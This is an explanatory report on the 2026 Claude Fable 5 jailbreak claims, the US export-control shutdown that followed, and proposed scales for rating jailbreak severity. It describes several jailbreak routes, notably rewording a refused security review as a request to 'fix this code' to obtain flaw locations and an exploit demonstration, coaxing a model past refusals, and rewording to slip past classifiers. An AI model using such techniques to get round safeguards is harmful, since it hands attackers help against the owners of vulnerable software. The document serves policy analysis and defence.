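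CAISI and the UK institute tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working attacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. TechInformed reports that K3 completed the network attack in one of its attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, K3 never ran code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

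The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards. On these tasks, an attacker who couldn't get past those safeguards would have had to use a model like K3 instead, with about 20 fewer successes out of 41. Strong safeguards therefore still mattered here, even though anyone could use an almost unguarded model.

That advantage is temporary. In April 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. If that gap is typical, safeguards on the best closed models keep a new ability away from most attackers for less than a year. The UK institute hopes for this time to prepare, but it probably helps less in biology than in hacking, because developing a vaccine or treatment can take longer. The gap may also be shrinking, since K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's hacking tasks as K3 had.

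FAR.AI's argument is stronger for models of similar ability. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were their developers' flagship models, so an attacker who switched to one of them might lose much less capability than by switching to an older open model. For requests that all four models can answer well, strengthening the two weakest sets of safeguards would do more for public safety than making Fable 5 harder to break.

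## Claude Fable 5: two jailbreak claims and a government shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later. In between, outsiders made two claims to have jailbroken it. Pliny the Liberator announced one publicly on X. Amazon researchers described the other in a private report, and when US officials learned of it, they put the model under export controls. People soon confused the two claims, but the evidence for each was different, and only Amazon's claim led to the shutdown.

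### The launch

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that helps defenders of important software find flaws before criminals do. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards against hacking.

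In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that many adversaries would value this level of hacking ability and be motivated to get around the safeguards. It thought preventing every universal jailbreak was "likely impossible", and aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. It also began keeping all conversations with its most capable models for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

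The pre-launch bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, but on launch day Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute announced "substantial progress" towards one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes him as saying that his team got malicious answers to single questions within hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps as an agent.

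### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the launch, Pliny claimed to have jailbroken the model by using several AI agents together to extract information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic reviewed the posted examples and disputed the claim. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. Overcoming those refusals does not switch off the classifiers.

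Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards.

SecurityWeek doesn't report which model wrote the other answers. It may have been Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that receives the requests Fable's classifiers flag. In that case the classifiers had worked, and Pliny's screenshots showed Opus's answers. Or some of Pliny's agents may have run on other models. Only Anthropic had the logs, so outsiders had to rely on its account of where the answers came from. They could examine the screenshots themselves, but information that is "already public" isn't necessarily harmless, since a model can save somebody a lot of time by gathering scattered facts.

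0DIN, which catalogues jailbreaks and sells security tools, also reported that eleven techniques already in its collection worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. But one of Anthropic's outside testers had tried 30 public techniques on harmful hacking requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Both results can be right if 0DIN's techniques overcame the model's refusals on subjects that the classifiers don't cover, so a count of working jailbreaks is of little use unless we know what each one got the model to do.

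Officials didn't mention Pliny's announcement in their accounts of why they acted, but confusion over the jailbreak claims began immediately. SiliconANGLE first linked the government's order to the UK institute's work. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", which could refer to Pliny's claim, Amazon's or the institute's.

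### How Amazon's report reached the government

Accounts differ on why Amazon was testing Fable 5. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the administration had asked the company for feedback, according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). A White House official told WIRED that Amazon regularly tests models that run on its systems, according to *The Once And Future Fable #3* by the blogger thezvi.

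Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. The Financial Times, however, reported that he had raised only this broader concern.

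At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). CNAS also refers to reports that several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model. If each company had done so independently, the government's case would be stronger, but Axios doesn't report what the callers told officials.

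On Friday the two sides spoke several times, and they disagree about how the calls went. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says that on a 1 p.m. call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak, but he did not persuade the officials.

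The next day David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version on X. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had "reluctantly" issued the order after he refused. Anthropic and government testers later spent more than two weeks on a fix, so one was hardly realistic on Friday afternoon, and complying then would have meant switching the model off.

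### The order of 12 June

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

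When Amodei called Lutnick to point out that the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Lutnick based the order on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require licences when technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority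 to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The jailbreak alone doesn't easily explain why the order included Mythos 5. Getting past Fable's safeguards can't make Mythos more dangerous, because Mythos already lacks those safeguards. The order also cut off defenders, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which was using Mythos.

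Officials had other worries about Mythos. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the administration had approved 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable launched. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reports that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The Verge later reported that the suspicion about the China-linked group came from an incident some weeks earlier.

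### "Fix this code"

Anthropic gave Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had helped create bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. She described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security. The researchers had taken open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked several models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

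Moussouris argues that this is ordinary defensive work and the most valuable thing a model can do for security. Defenders find flaws, fix them and check the fixes every day. She says the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because a model that won't repair insecure code is worse at protecting software.

The same work can help an attacker. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a person who asks for a repair also learns where the flaw is. A test script can also demonstrate an attack, because one way to check a repair is to try the attack it should stop. This may explain why Moussouris wrote of test scripts, while people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*) that the problem was "proofs of concept", meaning code that shows how to exploit a flaw.

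Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, mentioned only a few minor, previously known flaws. But by 30 June the company acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic tried could write the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In an open letter to the administration organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, nearly 150 security leaders argued that experts already used many models for this kind of work.

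MichaelLowe, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objects to this comparison, arguing that the demonstration mattered because the safeguards had failed, regardless of what it produced. Anthropic's classifiers are unlikely to detect whether a flaw is minor or already known. If they can't, an attacker could have used the same request on code with serious flaws that weaker models would miss.

This objection has merit. Anthropic's test shows that Amazon's examples were easy, but not what the technique would produce on harder ones. thezvi, who thinks there was no real jailbreak, proposes an experiment that would settle the question. Testers would take real, unrepaired software with a flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who didn't know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using the weaker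 models. If the Fable group did no better, the technique would give attackers no advantage over the weaker models. The official who spoke to Axios said the government also ran tests, but didn't describe the results.

Without such an experiment, the size of the danger remains uncertain. The technique did not give users Mythos's most worrying ability, which is to combine several flaws into a complete attack without human help. Someone relying on repair requests would have to build the attack by hand, use a weaker model or get past Fable's classifiers again, which would slow many attackers. But if only a model of this class can find a flaw, finding it may be the hardest part of the attack, and a repair could reveal it.

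MichaelLowe also doubts that attackers need a universal jailbreak, since they could use a narrow one until it stopped working and then switch to another. Anthropic counters this with monitoring. Each search for a new jailbreak leaves a record of failed attempts, which the company now keeps for 30 days. This defence works only if Anthropic notices the pattern before the attacker gets what they need.

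By this report's definition, Amazon found a mild jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused a request to look for flaws and then, after a change of wording, did work that required finding them. Moussouris and thezvi say it wasn't a jailbreak, because repairing code is what the model is for. The disagreement is partly about how to define a jailbreak.

### Who had seen the evidence

Most people who argued about Amazon's paper had not read it, and nearly everyone who had read it had something at stake.

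| Who | What they had seen | What they had at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its own tests | At least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, and many government customers |
| Anthropic | The paper, its own tests and its usage records | Lost sales and a planned stock-market launch |
| Katie Moussouris | The paper, at Anthropic's request | A security business, and a seat on a Commerce Department advisory committee |
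| Signatories of the open letter | Not the paper, according to Moussouris | Continued use of these models in their work |
| US officials | Amazon's findings and the government's own tests | An existing dispute with Anthropic, and the NSA's own use of Mythos |

These interests don't all favor the same side. Amazon stood to lose from any damage to Anthropic, so it is unlikely to have invented a problem, although it could have misjudged its severity. Moussouris publicly contradicted a department she advises. An unnamed official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", but her politics don't change what the paper contains, and thezvi had seen nobody dispute her description of the paper.

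Officials had a long-running quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The administration had responded by calling the company a "supply-chain risk". Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order.

The NSA's opinion should count for a lot because the agency has expertise in hacking, but the public knows little about what that opinion was. Cai and Haslett report that officials showed the agency Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Officials didn't say publicly whether they meant proof that the bypass worked or proof that it gave attackers a dangerous new ability. Anthropic accepts that the bypass worked, so proof of that would add little, but proof of a dangerous new ability would contradict Anthropic's tests.

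### Where the technique fell in the safety margin

Anthropic defended itself partly by pointing to its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifiers are also meant to block ambiguous requests, which are riskier than those in the margin but not clearly dangerous.

A made-up example shows how the margin protects against attacks. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and harmful requests score 60 or more. If the classifier blocks everything that scores 30 or more, a trick that lowers scores by 20 points lets through requests that would normally score below 50, none of which are harmful. A trick that lowers scores by 40 points lets through requests that would normally score below 70, including some harmful ones. The drawback is that when nobody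 is attacking, the classifier blocks every harmless request that scores between 30 and 60.

Anthropic uses the margin to classify jailbreaks by severity. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request that falls inside the margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one. Two kinds are more serious: narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of them. Anthropic classified Amazon's technique, and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June, as minor.

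That judgement is debatable. To repair the code, Fable 5 had to find security vulnerabilities, which Anthropic gives as an example of an ambiguous request. Amazon's technique therefore went beyond the margin, even if it still counts as minor under Anthropic's definition. The UK institute's work fits the category less well, because Davies wrote of "malicious responses" and malicious actions. That sounds more like a narrow harmful jailbreak, unless the answers were milder than his words suggest.

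The picture also depends on requests looking about as dangerous as they are. "Fix this code" looks just as harmless whether the code is a student's exercise or a power station's software. Classifiers that read the answer have more information, but a repair to a critical flaw can look much like a repair to a trivial one. A wider margin works well against tricks that only partly disguise a dangerous request. But when the request is undisguised and the danger depends on who owns the code, the developer has to block a lot of ordinary programming to get the same protection.

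### The repair

Anthropic's engineers reached Washington on Sunday 14 June and met government specialists the next day. The US official who spoke to Axios said the company first wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the NSA found its changes inadequate and asked for more.

Defenders got their access back first, when Lutnick exempted a group of trusted organisations from the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. The public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days, until 1 July, the day after the department lifted the remaining controls.

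The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish a figure for the increase. At launch, the safeguards had triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

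Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. She was right about that, but wrong if she also meant that nobody could block the technique.

The 99% figure applies to the technique as reported. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 69 attempts would give even odds of at least one success. Changing the wording matters more than repeating the request, because a programmer can ask for a repair in countless ways, and a classifier that catches all of them will also catch a lot of ordinary work.

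The classifier may also do little to keep this particular help from an attacker. When it blocks a request, the system sends the request to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests, so the user might still get a repair from the older model. The classifier is more useful when the code contains a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. The critics were worried about that case, and Anthropic's published comparison did not test it.

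Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That summary of CAISI's opinion is hard to reconcile with the official's account of CAISI rejecting the first changes. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong overall and still wanted this gap closed. But if it thought the old safeguards were that strong, the case for taking the model away from everyone looks weaker.

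*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter also listed Anthropic's promises to the government. The company agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

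Anthropic's published commitments are more specific. It will give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with company staff to help. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to work on a voluntary industry standard.

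Some of this would have helped in June, although Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had also told officials the planned release date several times and that they had not objected. Anthropic had commercial reasons to agree as well. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration, or the threat of another shutdown, could have damaged the company's plans to go public.

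### Ready for attacks but not for a claim

Anthropic had prepared for jailbreaks as a technical problem. It had said that some would succeed, added layers of protection to limit the damage, and kept records so it could investigate. But when Amazon reported a jailbreak, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious it was, who should check it, or whether the model should stay available in the meantime. They argued about these questions in a few hours of phone calls.

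On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for the government to examine powerful models before release. But the testing was not due to start until 31 July, according to thezvi, so Anthropic could not have used it without delaying the model for weeks.

CNAS recommended that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variations, try it on other companies' models and advise the rest of the government on how to respond. Trying the attack on other models would have been especially useful in June, because a neutral team could have checked within days Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic made that claim on the first evening but published the full comparison only on 30 June, and it was defending its own product.

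A process also needs a rule for what to do before the facts are known. thezvi is scornful of the government's case but thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down first and argued afterwards, partly because refusing an angry administration was likely to end badly. thezvi also thinks companies should be in the habit of complying, because officials may one day have good grounds for such a request.

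Anthropic had already answered a version of this argument. It wrote that a standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The UK institute's findings support the company, because by December 2025 the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak, which is worse than a narrow one, in every system whose safeguards they had tested. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process with clear rules, based on technical facts.

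Both positions make sense if the suspension is short. A company could agree to suspend a model for a few days while a neutral team checked the claim, then restore it unless the team found a serious danger. The June suspension had no time limit, and nobody had announced what result would end it. A mistaken suspension also harms the people who use the model. Anthropic said it had released the model to hundreds of millions of people, and the British MP Al Carns said hospitals and researchers had been using it. The defenders who lost Mythos 5 had been using it to find flaws before criminals did.

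The government also had few options between doing nothing and forcing a shutdown. CNAS lists some, such as fixing the particular jailbreak or limiting access to people who have proved their identity. Anthropic could not limit access this way at short notice because it couldn't verify who its users were. A developer that expects attackers could build a restricted mode before launch, so that it can respond to a credible report by tightening access for some users instead of shutting the model down for everyone.

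The response to Amazon's report may also discourage people from reporting future jailbreaks. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. Developers that expect determined attackers depend on skilled outsiders to find weaknesses first, and those outsiders may hesitate to report a weakness if doing so can take a product off the market overnight. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun work on a shared severity scale, which companies would be able to use to assess such reports.

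## Rating how dangerous a jailbreak is

A screenshot of a forbidden answer shows that a model produced it once, but not whether the answer is correct, how many attempts it took, whether the technique works on other requests, or whether an attacker could have found the information elsewhere. Anthropic and US officials had no agreed way to weigh these questions when they argued over Amazon's report in June 2026. A few days after the shutdown, Willison complained that non-technical decision-makers had heard for months about the unique danger of models that can "craft cyber attacks", and now looked ready to ban any model that helps people secure their code.

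Better grading can partly settle how dangerous a jailbreak is. A crude automated grader counts a jailbreak as successful whenever the model doesn't refuse, even if the answer is vague or wrong. *JADES* (2025) describes a method based on how human examiners mark an answer point by point. The system splits the harmful question into sub-questions, checks whether the answer deals with each one, and calculates an overall score. If a question has five equally important parts and the answer covers two, it would score 40%, while the crude grader would give it full marks.

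But even a complete and accurate answer adds little danger if the attacker could have copied it from a textbook. Rating the danger therefore also means comparing the answer with what attackers can already do.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale at the start of July 2026. It covers only hacking and has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

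Graders score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What graders assess | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Help that scanners or weaker models already give | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many different types of attack |
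| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it confidential | A technique that is public, or almost as easy to find as if it were |

Capability gain, also called uplift, concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak would score high on capability gain but low on ease of weaponization if it could produce attacks that no human hacker could write but took an expert prompter a week to reproduce. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 suspected flaws and only five are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out those five.

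The scores on the four axes are added together, and the total determines the level. Adding makes sense if each point stands for a multiplication of the risk, as Anthropic suggests when it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". Suppose that every point multiplies the risk by the same factor *b*. With scores of *g*, *r*, *w* and *d* on the four axes, the risk is then proportional to

*b*^*g* × *b*^*r* × *b*^*w* × *b*^*d* = *b*^(*g* + *r* + *w* + *d*)

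This simplified formula isn't Anthropic's own, but it shows why the scale needs a special rule for zero capability gain. A zero on any axis multiplies the risk by 1, so it doesn't cancel the other scores. A public prompt that worked the first time on every kind of task could get a high total even if it gave attackers no capability they didn't already have. Anthropic avoids this by ending the scoring when capability gain is zero and rating the jailbreak CJS-0.

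Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

The total sets a floor, so graders may raise the final level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

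- One of the outputs is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another that the developer hasn't yet fixed.

The floor makes it harder for a developer to explain away an embarrassing total, but the developer can still choose low scores. A zero for capability gain is enough to reduce the rating to CJS-0.

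### How a rating can fall to zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used logging tool. If somebody had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If somebody jailbreaks a model into finding it today, the gain is zero, because every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating changes because other tools have improved.

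A rating therefore needs a date, and graders have to revise it as other tools catch up. CAISI estimated that a leading open-weight model was about eight months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that many gains in hacking capability will disappear within a year. A jailbreak's rating can then fall even if the safeguards it defeats don't improve.

Rating a jailbreak by the danger it adds also means that one company's weak safeguards can lower the ratings of jailbreaks in another company's models. If Grok or an open-weight model gives the same help without a jailbreak, a jailbreak that gets it from Claude adds little danger. The low rating is correct about added danger, but it is a poor measure of how well Anthropic's safeguards work. If every developer judged its own failures this way, each could cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to hurry to fix its own.

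When a technique works on many models, the sensible comparison is with what attackers could do before it appeared. Suppose one prompt unlocked the three most capable models on the same day. A grader who rated each model in turn and counted the other two jailbroken models as "existing tools" would find no capability gain in any of them, although attackers had gained a great deal.

### Scoring Amazon's report

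Amazon's technique for getting help from Fable 5 is harder to rate than Log4Shell. The scores below are an unofficial reading of the draft rules and do not come from Anthropic, Amazon or the government.

| Axis | Unofficial score | Reason for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | Three other models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tried could write the one exploit demonstration |
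| Breadth | Low, but above zero | The technique worked on several flaws, but only through requests to repair code |
| Ease of weaponization | Middle | The wording was simple, but turning the output into test scripts took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Full | Any programmer might ask a model to "fix this code", and the wording is now public |

The zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so the last three rows don't count and the result is CJS-0. That fits Anthropic's description of the technique as a minor jailbreak.

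The first row is the weak point, because nobody has published a test of whether the technique would also make Fable 5 reveal flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says it doesn't want attackers to have a jailbreak that does this reliably. If Amazon's technique did, the capability gain would be high, perhaps 3 or 4, the other three axes would also count, and the rating would be well above CJS-0. A careful grader could record CJS-0 for what Amazon demonstrated and mark it as provisional until somebody had tested the technique on flaws that are harder to find.

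The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic, which divides hacking requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Repairing simple or known flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other tools can find is low-risk. But developing exploits is high-risk, and Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block high-risk requests. Amazon therefore got the model to do something Anthropic had meant to prevent, even though any of the other models could have done it. The CJS rating measures added danger and isn't designed to show that kind of failure.

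In defending the model, Katie Moussouris argued that the behaviour couldn't be fixed. If she was right, graders would have had a reason to raise the jailbreak's danger rating, but Anthropic's new classifier removed that reason.

### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published four axes on 26 June, four days before Anthropic first outlined its criteria. Two of them are close to Anthropic's. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the content is, with a low rating for capabilities people already have. "Diffusion" measures how many people can get or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anybody who can copy a published prompt.

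"Universality" is similar to breadth but also covers subjects other than hacking. A prompt that works for both hacking and biology would rank above one that works only for hacking. A scale limited to hacking can't measure that difference.

The remaining axis, "depth", has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. It distinguishes between jailbreaks that work for one question, those that last through a conversation, and those that last through a long task that the model carries out as an agent. The UK AI Security Institute's work on Fable 5 progressed from single answers to actions in several steps. CNAS's graders would record that progress as an increase in depth, while Anthropic's would have to record it under capability gain or ease of weaponization.

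CNAS gives no formula for combining its axes. It wants CAISI and the NSA to use them in a permanent process for deciding how severe a jailbreak is and when it is safe to make public. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

CNAS wants the strength of the government's response to match the assessed risk. Some responses wouldn't involve the model. For example, if a jailbreak let many more people attack a certain kind of system, the government could help the owners of those systems strengthen them. But CNAS doesn't specify how bad an assessment would have to be to justify cutting off public access, the question that divided Anthropic and the government in June.

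Anthropic has promised to begin deploying temporary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid or the banking system. It says it is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Few people would dispute the need to act in such a case, but the need was much less clear with Amazon's report.

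### What software security learned from CVSS

Anthropic modeled the scale on CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A flaw's base score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how much damage a successful attack would do, but not on what other tools can do. Log4Shell has the maximum base score of 10 and kept it after scanners could detect the flaw. The CJS scale rates the help an attacker gets from the model, not the flaw itself, so a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell today would score zero even though computers that still have the flaw are in as much danger as before.

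CVSS gave companies and governments a common language, but it also shows how people misuse a single number. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works about as well as choosing at random. The score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since stopped basing its repair requirements on CVSS and now uses a decision framework called SSVC. Security teams can also consult EPSS, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days.

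Jailbreak ratings could go wrong in the same way. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is much more serious in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot, but Anthropic's four axes don't cover what the model has access to. The omission matters more when an attacker takes over another company's agent than when they use a model from their own account to plan an attack on somebody else, which is the case Anthropic had in mind. The company running the agent would have to adjust the rating for its own systems, and Resilient Cyber expects that most companies won't, because most never did so with CVSS.

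### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

The forum's backing is broader than Anthropic's original group of partners. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony by the forum's executive director, lists six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic's draft hadn't named Meta or OpenAI as partners. But the list doesn't include SpaceXAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose models FAR.AI broke easily. Even if every member adopted the system, some of the developers with the weakest safeguards could ignore it.

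OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, is developing another scale, AIVSS. It covers many AI security problems besides jailbreaks, including attacks that tamper with a model's training data. Resilient Cyber's author calls AIVSS the most natural place for a jailbreak rating, but is a founding member of the project, which is a reason to discount that opinion a little. The author also worries that each company or regulator will otherwise invent its own rating. That worry is reasonable, since it would be hard to compare ratings from two companies that defined "high" differently.

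### Developers as their own graders

The most obvious objection to these industry scales is that developers have a reason to rate their own failures leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make this case in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside attacks, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity. He and Barton-Cooper also complain that developers often grade reports against rules outsiders can't see, and that a flaw one company considers critical may barely interest another.

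They welcome the CJS scale because it is at least public. An outsider who knows the rules can work out a score and argue about it, as with Amazon's report. But graders can still disagree substantially. If one grader scores a jailbreak one point higher than another on each of the four axes, their totals differ by four. The rules also don't help an outsider who hasn't seen the jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics so that a pattern of lenient grading would be visible. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to do the grading.

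Developers can argue that they know things an outsider doesn't, such as who has used a technique and whether the monitoring would have caught them. That is a good reason to involve them, but a weak reason to let them make the final decision, because an independent grader could ask for the logs. Anthropic did consult an outsider, Moussouris, on Amazon's report, and she said the company wasn't paying her, according to an account that Willison quotes. But Anthropic chose her, and she gave her opinion after the government had acted.

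### Comparisons that testers can't publish

Capability gain is the most important axis and the hardest to measure. Testers have to decide which tools count as the baseline, what kind of attacker to assume, and how much time that attacker has. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question for AI risk assessment in general and suggested that companies would benefit from a common approach.

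The best evidence that a jailbreak is dangerous is that it lets a model find software flaws no other tool can find. To show this, testers need real software with unrepaired flaws. Publishing the details would help attackers, but without them the public has to trust whoever ran the test.

The secrecy doesn't have to be permanent. Testers could report the flaws to the software's owners, record the results, and publish the comparison after the owners fix the flaws. A neutral body such as CAISI could also announce a score and keep the evidence confidential. This would work only if both the developer and the public trusted that body, and the dispute over Fable 5 gave both some reason to doubt it.

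A rating system that needs weeks of testing also can't guide a decision that officials make within about a day, as they did in June, so graders would have to start with a provisional score. The CJS rules don't help much with this, because they end the scoring after a provisional 0, and a provisional 4 could cause panic.

### When publication raises the score

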